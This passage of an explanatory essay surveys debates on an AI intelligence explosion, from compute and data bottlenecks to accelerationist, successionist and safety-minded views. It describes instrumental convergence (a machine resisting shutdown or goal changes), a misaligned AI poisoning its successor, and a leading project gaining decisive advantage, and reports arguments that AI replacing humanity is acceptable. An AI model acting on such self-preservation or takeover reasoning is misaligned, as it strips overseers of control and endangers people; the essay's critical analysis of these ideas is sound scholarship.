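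Their other version measures experiments by how many near-frontier training runs a company's computing can support. Suppose a company's research computing grows a hundredfold, but its largest models also need a hundred times as much computing to train. It can run a hundred times as many small experiments, but no more full-sized ones. With this measure, the same companies' data give a σ close to zero, which means extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra chips. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms do not remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computing each experiment needs but make the large training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

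The outcome therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But small tests can be misleading. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts recent progress in initial training at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

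If new algorithms continue to help mainly at larger scales, progress would stall once the number of chips stopped growing, even with good ideas. But the economists suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because companies kept building them, which left little reason to look for algorithms that help without more chips. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for those.

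A company could largely settle how much computing power limits research by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, computing power would be a weak constraint. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the need for computing power grows with model size.

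This objection has held up better than any other in 2026. Anthropic's doubled pace did not test it, because the company's stock of chips was still growing. If experiments do need ever more computing power, then electricity, money and local politics also limit the pace of progress. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The last tenth of the work

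Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it instantly, but people still need ten days for the rest. The project now takes ten days, so research goes ten times as fast, and making the AI cleverer or quicker at its own part cannot speed it up further. If the AI instead took nine days to do its share, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of only 5.3 times. In general, if people still have to do a fraction *h* of the work at their old speed, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*.

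AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, shows the effect on a small scale. In 2025 it made one component of the training software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the component took up about a twentieth of the run.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves what it can and then progress slows. Some components also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

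A tenfold cap still leaves ample room for an explosion as defined here, and the cap rises to twentyfold if AI takes over half of the remaining tenth of the work. An explosion can therefore happen while humans still do part of it, but their share must become small and keep shrinking, or the pace will level off.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen across several fields of research at once. Automating research in one field, such as software, makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Together these effects can outweigh diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues draw on this work to argue that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware. Because hardware takes years to improve, their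 argument supports the possibility of an explosion in the wider economy more than a sudden one inside a single company.

Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate. For years the favourite candidate was research taste, the ability to judge which experiment is worth running, but that now looks less likely. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next on AI research problems. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and choosing a next step is easier than choosing a research programme. GPT-6 also still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. The idea that a fixed and sizeable part of research requires humans now seems less plausible, but any part that still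 does would limit how much AI can speed up research.

### Data and training time

More researchers do not help much if their models have no data left to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI systems can generate some of this data themselves, for example by writing many mathematics problems, attempting them, and keeping only the solutions that pass a check. They can also practise in simulated environments that reward success.

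This method suits AI research well because an agent can change training code, run it, and measure the result, but it suits biology badly because cells take time to grow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Developers may benefit only once from filtering bad text out of the training data, but AI could help build practice environments for a long time. The need for data now seems to slow progress only a little on skills that a computer can score, but a lot on many others.

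Training time is harder to work around. Adding AI researchers does not shorten a three-month run on the same chips unless they find a more efficient method. If they made training eight times as efficient, the developer could match the old model in about 11 days or train for three months and get a much better one, but could not have the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is lacking and that it is unclear how much developers can gain by making training more efficient or by working further on existing models. Long runs seem more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one, since each model can be much better than the last even if a new one arrives only every three months.

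### Checkable work and everything else

Automating AI research might not soon make AI good at everything, though many forecasts assume it will. Reed calls this assumption "almost the default story of AI progress" in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). An AI system might become very good at making models score higher on tests without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

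Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with progress concentrated in software, mathematics, games and other work that a computer can check.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same fact. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has recently excelled, because in both an AI system can check its answers, practise thousands of times, and persistently combine ideas from distant fields. Where these conditions have held, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. This is a strong argument that the narrow loop can run, but no reason to expect equal progress where answers are hard to check.

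Even an AI system with every intellectual skill would face bottlenecks in the economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of AI that speeds up writing a hundredfold but does nothing for construction. The economy might only double in size, because people would still need buildings. This is the same arithmetic as before, with about half the work left unautomated. So far, the wider effects of AI have been modest. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that the economists cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

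The gap might close quickly. A narrow system searching for ways to raise test scores might discover how to make AI learn from a few examples, or keep learning while it works, which would help with almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, though nobody has shown that it is likely. A narrow explosion could also be harmful, because breaking into a computer system is checkable work too, since an attack either succeeds or fails.

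The AI systems of 2026 support this objection more than they undermine it, because their most impressive gains have been in mathematics and code, where the objection would lead one to expect them. The objection gives reason to think an explosion would have limited effects on the world, but it doesn't show that AI research itself cannot accelerate.

### Can a mind improve itself?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a more basic objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body, environment and culture, so there is no general quantity for a machine to increase without limit. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not cope well. Most of what makes people capable is also outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. Very few people with exceptionally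 high IQs solve great scientific problems, so Chollet thinks circumstances, rather than brainpower, usually limit what people achieve.

In his view, civilisation is what designs better tools for thinking, and it has improved itself for centuries without an intelligence explosion. Science has far more researchers, better instruments and faster communication than a century ago, yet he saw it advancing at a roughly steady rate.

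In a reply that December, Yudkowsky argued that humans came to dominate the planet they share with chimpanzees because human brains are better at learning from almost any part of it. Different environments share much of their structure, so a mind does not need a separate talent for each.

Language models have since weakened one half of Chollet's argument. They learned from the written record of human culture instead of having to build their own, and millions of copies can share tools and findings. The other half, that an AI researcher depends on its surroundings for chips, experiments and feedback, has held up. Chollet's account of science as a self-improving system with steady output is a version of the diminishing-returns objection. Adding more minds may also produce less than proportional gains. According to Smith, Naam has argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people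 believe.

### How much proof does the claim need?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues mainly that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, rather than that an explosion is impossible. Few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, so the claim that machine intelligence will do so until it far exceeds our own is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. Thorstad examined the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom and found that they did not provide it.

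He also pointed to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The same is true of AI in general, at least as Epoch's index measures it. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of about 15 points on the index for every tenfold increase in effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency).

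Even if scores on the index rise linearly, research productivity could grow exponentially, because gains of about 9% per point would compound. Nobody knows how closely test scores and usefulness are related in general.

Thorstad is right to demand strong evidence for the claim he attacks, that growth will continue until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. Good never gave enough evidence to justify his word "unquestionably." But the claim that AI research will speed up tenfold for a year or two is much smaller and needs less evidence. A government needs even less to justify preparing for such a speedup, just as people insure their houses without proof that there will be a fire. When Thorstad wrote, the case for an explosion rested mostly on philosophical argument. It now includes measurements, which make a temporary acceleration considerably more believable but leave the extreme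 claim about as speculative as before.

### Could one project leave the world behind?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks debating this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about what counts as evidence and about where an explosion would happen. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights could build an AI that improved itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. Hanson thought that progress comes from a great many small improvements, scattered across organisations that buy from, copy and learn from one another, so one project could not outgrow the rest of the world, just as one town could not.

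Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something right. Today's leading systems need enormous data centres, thousands of staff and much of humanity's written knowledge, and several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, which fits Hanson's view. In Yudkowsky's favour, a few general methods, applied at scale, have replaced the many separately built modules and stores of hand-entered knowledge that other researchers once expected AI to need.

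Ideas and abilities still spread. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. At the present pace, that is a modest lead. If the leader's pace rose tenfold, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old rate. A company could also extend its lead by keeping its best models for its own research. Hanson's objection still counts against a lone genius in a basement, but it is much weaker against a company with a huge data centre and a few months' head start.

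### What AI researchers think

AI researchers have assessed the argument in several surveys. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 responded, though not all of them saw every question.

One question described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct.

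| Answer in 2016 | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. Opinion hardly changed, with slightly more than half of those who answered this question in 2023 giving the argument at least an about-even chance of being correct, compared with half in 2016.

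Researchers in the field were thus divided well before AI wrote most of its developers' code, and only a minority dismissed the argument outright. The survey question is easier to agree with than the one discussed here because it takes the automation of research for granted, but harder because it is about technology in general. Someone who expects factories and clinical trials to slow progress could answer "unlikely" and still expect an explosion in AI. Response rates were also low, at 21% in 2016 and about 15% in 2023.

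In a small pilot study that METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

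## Who hopes for it, and why?

People who want an intelligence explosion disagree about what it would bring. Some expect cures, long lives and cheap goods, while others expect machines to take over from humanity and still want to speed this up. Many call themselves accelerationists, a word the academic Benjamin Noys coined in 2008 for the ideas of Nick Land, a philosopher he was criticising.

### Nick Land's runaway process

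Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a group that mixed French theory with science fiction, rave music and amphetamines. According to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, he started from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had argued in 1972 that the revolutionary path was to push the market further instead of resisting it. In his 1994 talk *Meltdown*, Land imagined that path leading to an Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" as markets "learn to manufacture intelligence".

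Land's argument describes a feedback loop in which competition forces companies to buy better machines, and the profits from those machines pay for even better ones. People start the loop, but eventually the machines do the designing and investing too, and it can run without people. Land therefore treats capitalism and AI as a single process at different stages. In his 2014 essay "Teleoplexy", he wrote that "Acceleration is techonomic time", combining "technology" and "economics" in one word. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* connects that word with Nomic, a game whose players change the rules as they play.

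Good's feedback loop starts with a machine that designs its successor, whereas Land thinks the whole economy does the designing. On his account, the process began centuries ago, and an intelligence explosion would be its final stage. He once described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of its enemy's resources. He seems to mean this fairly literally. In October 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that the spirits in his group's early writing were roughly "time-traveling AIs from the future". The feedback loop doesn't need time travel, though, because any process that keeps whatever helps it grow will look afterwards as if it had been aiming at its result.

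Land thinks people cannot control this process and should not want to. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argues that events speed up while institutions lose their ability to make decisions, until "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." He also sees little worth protecting, because he values intelligence rather than the species that currently has most of it. In the 1990s he wrote of a "human security system" that was holding capitalism back. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes his most famous line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* concludes that this kind of accelerationism relies on an explosive development of AI and celebrates the human extinction it expects to follow.

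His argument about timing has some force, since an explosion would by definition be too fast for ordinary lawmaking. But it may still be possible to slow the process itself, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories and governments already restrict who may buy them. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, finds that he describes real tendencies in capitalism, but that contradictions in his account give reason to doubt that capital is breaking free of human beings. His forecasts have a mixed record. He praised neural networks in 1994, long before they dominated AI, but in 1995 he told The Guardian that "a really big upheaval is coming in 1996".

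Land left academia in the late 1990s and later reappeared in Shanghai. In the early 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy. Its best-known figure, Curtis Yarvin, wants states to operate as businesses. Yarvin coined the term "the Cathedral" for the universities, media and officials who, in his view, enforce progressive opinion. In 2013 Land defined the Cathedral as whatever would be needed "to prevent acceleration into a techno-commercial Singularity". He wanted "exit", an escape from democratic politics, for example into new city-states. Lyddon's *Notes towards an accelerationist theology* finds that for accelerationists today exit typically means an intelligence explosion.

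Land's loop gives little support to this politics. A dictatorship can stop a technology at least as easily as a parliament can. Someone could also accept every step of the loop and still conclude that voters should control it.

Land was surprised when people close to the neoreactionaries came near to power in Washington through an election, a route the movement had dismissed. He told Compact in late 2025 that Donald Trump's return had put him in "back to the drawing board mode". His advice has not changed much. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak.

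Early in 2026 Land spoke to about a hundred people at a mansion in San Francisco. Afterwards a young crowd joined him around a fire pit, and many of them mentioned working for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reprint of a New Yorker report, records that the musician Grimes asked him what would happen once AI improved itself and locked people out. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". This doesn't answer her worry, because if a machine could persuade anyone of anything, her agreement would not show that the outcome was good.

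### Acceleration under a plan

Some on the left wanted to keep the technology but rejected Land's conclusions. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published by Critical Legal Thinking in 2013, the political theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions, whereas real acceleration would let people choose the direction.

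Williams and Srnicek also think capitalism now holds technology back. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but they argue that work has instead spread into the rest of life, while companies fight over patents and sell marginally better gadgets. They want to repurpose the existing systems of production, finance and logistics for common ends, rather than destroy them, under an economic plan that uses modern data and modelling. One of their examples is Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that tried to coordinate state-owned factories through a computer network.

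None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Williams and Srnicek think much of the potential of existing technology is still unused, and warn readers never to believe "that technology will be sufficient to save us". Their programme depends on political organisation and could succeed or fail at the present pace of AI progress.

They want collective control, but not always by familiar democratic means. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies, and they accept that secrecy and hierarchy have a place in effective politics. But if people cannot vote the planners out, it is hard to see how anyone would find out whether the plan serves them. The Italian theorist Franco Berardi objects that acceleration only adds to the power of capital, an argument that *Critique of Accelerationism* sets against the manifesto. The history of AI since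 2013 tends to support him, because the most capable systems now run in data centres that very few organisations can afford.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out its theory, following an earlier post by a writer called Swarthy. "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. He has since founded a company, Extropic, which received $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

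The central argument has three steps:

1. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life, intelligence, companies and markets are successive products of this tendency. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence, an idea that a note to the post traces to Land.
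3. The universe thus favours larger and smarter civilisations. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay, places the principle in step 1 at the core of the movement. It rests on a real theorem, which compares the probability of a physical process with that of the same process running backwards:

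- probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(*S*/*k*)

Here *S* is the total entropy that the process produces, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a tiny fixed number. If *S* is ten times *k*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But the formula alone doesn't show which of two different futures is more likely, such as one with a superintelligence and one without, because that also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them.

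Producing a lot of entropy does not distinguish civilisation either, since the Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. Beff Jezos could answer that a civilisation turns energy into "utility" and not just heat, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as useful, which cannot be derived from thermodynamics.

Even if the physics were right, the fact that nature tends toward something would be no reason to approve of it. Philosophers call this inference the naturalistic fallacy. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients for younger living things. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, followers of e/acc reply to this objection that fighting the universe is pointless.

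That reply changes the subject from what is good to what is inevitable, and it undermines the movement's purpose. If people can hasten the outcome, they can presumably delay it too, so they need a reason to prefer hastening it to delaying it.

E/acc has a better argument, which does not depend on the will of the universe. Beff Jezos argues that regulators work with simple models of a chaotic system and that a central authority's mistakes hurt everyone below it, so society adapts better through many competing experiments. He cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which holds that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. This is a serious case against letting one office decide how AI develops. But selection only works if something survives the failures. Evolution continued after most species went extinct because others survived, but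 no other civilisation would be left to carry on if ours made a fatal mistake with its first superintelligence.

The post doesn't explain how AI would automate AI research or how fast that would happen. It refers to "having faith" in the process. So e/acc welcomes an intelligence explosion but adds no evidence that one will happen.

### Humanity's heirs

E/acc's founders say it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether intelligence runs on brains or chips. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Part of e/acc is therefore close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

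Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the best-known early statement of this view, *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded future robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He later wrote that people should give the robots every advantage and bow out when humans had nothing left to contribute.

The most prominent living advocate is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

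1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because all four steps could take centuries. The fourth step is the weakest. Humans did come to dominate less intelligent animals, but the most intelligent people don't generally rule everyone else. Whether an AI gains power also depends on what it tries to do and what people allow it to control.

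Sutton accepts that succession could go badly even if it is inevitable, so he gives a separate reason to welcome it. He divides the history of the universe into four great stages: stars, planets, life, and now designed beings that can themselves design. He thinks people should be proud of starting the fourth stage and can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

Patel agreed with all four steps but did not share Sutton's pride. He argued that even if AIs counted as humanity's children, the Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. By the end they agreed more. Patel wanted to give AIs good values,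 as parents do with children, and Sutton stressed that change should be voluntary. Sutton's emphasis on voluntary change is an important concession, because most people might refuse, and an inevitable succession would happen whether or not they consented.

Sutton has kept making the case in public. In 2025 he warned against centralised control of AI based on fear and called philosophy just a hobby, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. In *The future of AI*, a February talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again described AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and urged his audience to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

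It is less clear whether Elon Musk hopes for an intelligence explosion. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) interprets him as thinking that people exist to bring about superintelligence. But he has warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, and someone can believe that humans are preparing the way for machines without welcoming it.

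Successionists often assume that greater intelligence carries greater worth. Beff Jezos compares people who put humans first with those who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. This comparison assumes what it needs to prove. Astronomers could show by observation that the Earth goes round the Sun, but no observation shows that a being matters more because it is cleverer. Few people judge one another's worth this way or think that a physicist's life is worth more than a toddler's.

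A more careful successionist would say that experiences such as joy, love and understanding matter, and that machines could have far more of them than people do. This argument has merit, but it depends on whether machines can have experiences, which nobody knows. Verdon answers that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious ones, which would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. He gives no evidence for that, and if he is wrong, the future he hopes for might contain no one able to enjoy it. Even if he is right, the argument only supports adding happy machines to the world, not replacing humans with them.

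### Andreessen and the machines that work for us

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and the investment firm a16z, brought accelerationism to a much wider audience. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" and uses Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. Land expects this machine to discard humanity, but Andreessen writes that it "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, on Earth and beyond.

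An intelligence explosion appears only briefly in the manifesto. Andreessen believes that people are "poised for an intelligence takeoff", and wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop that would "drive them both to infinity". As they become cheaper, he expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He doesn't explain how AI would come to improve itself, and most of his case doesn't depend on it. Free markets, nuclear power and falling prices would have the same merits if AI progressed slowly. He also writes that change "only happens on the margin", which fits badly with driving intelligence and energy to infinity.

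Some of Andreessen's promises would be harder to keep if an explosion happened. He argues that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's finding that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because their own time is limited. An explosion could largely remove that limit. If a company could run as many AI workers as it liked for ten cents an hour each, no employer would pay a person more than ten cents for the same hour's work, except where customers preferred a human. People might still find jobs, but the wages would be too low to live on.

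Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to society. The share is so low largely because competitors copy new ideas. A company whose research was years ahead of everyone else's might keep much more.

Critics raised other objections as soon as the manifesto appeared. Andreessen insists that his philosophy is material, not political, and that techno-optimists are not utopians. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejected both claims. The first denial is especially hard to believe because the manifesto's list of enemies includes tech ethics, risk management and the United Nations' development goals. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objects that he ignores or belittles evidence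 of social and economic harm. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

### The price of waiting

Most people who hope for an intelligence explosion want AI to cure diseases, slow ageing and make everyone richer. Kurzweil's 2024 book predicts that by around 2030 medicine will each year add more than a year to the life expectancy of those who take full advantage of it. Andreessen concludes, as Yudkowsky once did, that slowing AI kills people, and he calls deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

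The claim that delay would lead to deaths would be true if AI could cure diseases, but delay could still save more lives by reducing the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. If that year lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, waiting would still save more of the people now living. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

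The calculation shows that the size of the risk, and what people would do with the extra time, matter more than the death toll that Andreessen emphasises. It does not show that delay is right, since a wasted year might not reduce the risk. Delay would probably also cause fewer than 60 million deaths, because even if a software-driven explosion quickly suggested thousands of promising drugs, somebody would still have to make them and test them on patients, often for years.

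### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it usually has large costs. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could produce minds that surpass people and take control from them. He was equally afraid of trying to prevent this by having one government or company control AI on everyone's behalf.

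His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. The idea is to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and to prefer those that don't put anyone in charge. He gave examples from several fields:

- Against pandemics: better air filtering, early detection and faster vaccines
- Against hacking: software whose security people can prove mathematically
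- Against disinformation: tools that let users with opposing views jointly flag misleading posts
- Against disasters and war: local sources of energy and food

D/acc is a response to e/acc that keeps its preference for competition and many experiments but rejects the idea that every technology should be accelerated equally. It also gives people who worry about AI something to build, which calls for restraint alone do not.

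Defence and attack are not always easy to separate. An AI that finds weaknesses in software can help the owner repair them or a criminal exploit them. Speed is a bigger problem. If AI made ten years of progress in one year, the world would still need many years to install air filters and rewrite its old software, so the defences would fall behind just when people needed them.

Buterin recognised this. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested holding the developers, owners and users of AI legally liable for harm, and keeping a stronger measure in reserve. Under that measure, large AI chips would run only if they received new signatures each week from several international bodies. At a critical moment, those bodies could withhold the signatures and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The signatures would cover either all such chips or none, so the bodies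 could not favour one company or country. Although a techno-optimist, Buterin proposed this because he doubted that defences could otherwise keep up with an intelligence explosion.

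## Who fears it, and what do they want done?

Most people who fear an intelligence explosion share Buterin's doubt that defences could keep up with it. Many of them would worry about very capable AI even if it arrived slowly, but they think a sudden arrival would make every danger harder to handle. They agree much less about what to do. Some want to stop the research, some want to steer it or prepare for its effects, and some worry mainly about who would control the result.

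### Why speed matters

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 all arriving within ten years. MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Moorhouse is his colleague at the research institute Forethought. In their compressed century, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

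The problem in this example is that technology advances faster but people don't think or act any faster. It is as if inventions came at the old pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would make worse decisions under fast progress, not that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

Some dangers would also speed up more than the protection against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace with each other because both are mostly digital.

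Speed can also turn a small lead into dominance. Suppose two economies follow the same growth curve, with one slightly ahead in time. Under steady exponential growth, the leader stays larger by a constant ratio. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio widens, and the rival may soon be too weak to challenge the leader even though it falls no further behind in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the curve e^(*t*²). A leader one unit of time ahead is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival reaches *t* = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival reaches *t* = 2.

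The last reason is that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" the successor it builds, in the words of Chan and colleagues. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of carrying a serious flaw that its makers miss. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 40%, however long they take. But people have a year to notice a flaw in each system if a generation takes a year, and only about five weeks if all ten arrive in one year. In the faster case, they may depend on AI systems with the same flaw to do the checking, and may have lost the expertise to do it themselves.

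### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined such worries into a case for expecting catastrophe unless people find a way to prevent it. The argument has five steps:

1. *An explosion is a serious possibility.* The speed of improvement depends on the effort that goes into a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve, which Bostrom calls its recalcitrance. Once AI supplies most of the effort, intelligence could rise very fast if recalcitrance stays low.
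2. *The leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely.
3. *Intelligence does not determine goals.* A superintelligence could want almost anything.
4. *Almost any goal gives a reason to seek the same few things*, such as survival and resources.
5. *A superintelligence whose goal leaves people out would therefore have a reason to take the resources they live on*, and its advantage would give it the means.

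In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book's chapter on strategic advantage, Katja Grace (2014) explains the reasoning behind the second step. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If an explosion took less time than that, the leader could finish before anyone else had properly started.

Bostrom had already defended the third and fourth steps in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and argues that such skill can serve any end, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He calls this claim the orthogonality thesis. In his view, it holds even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could plan superbly without that understanding. The thesis concerns which minds are possible,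 not which ones developers are likely to build.

The fourth step, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with very different goals would have reason to avoid being switched off or having their goals changed. A machine whose goal is to count sand would count less of it in either case, so it has a reason to prevent both even if it doesn't fear death. Bostrom compares this with tax returns. People have no natural urge to fill them out, but most do because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

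Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a section to Grace's guide, objected early to the second step. Like Hanson, he expected the rest of the world to outpace any small group. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That looked far-fetched in 2014, but Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. By Christiano's estimate, a company with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredfold jump.

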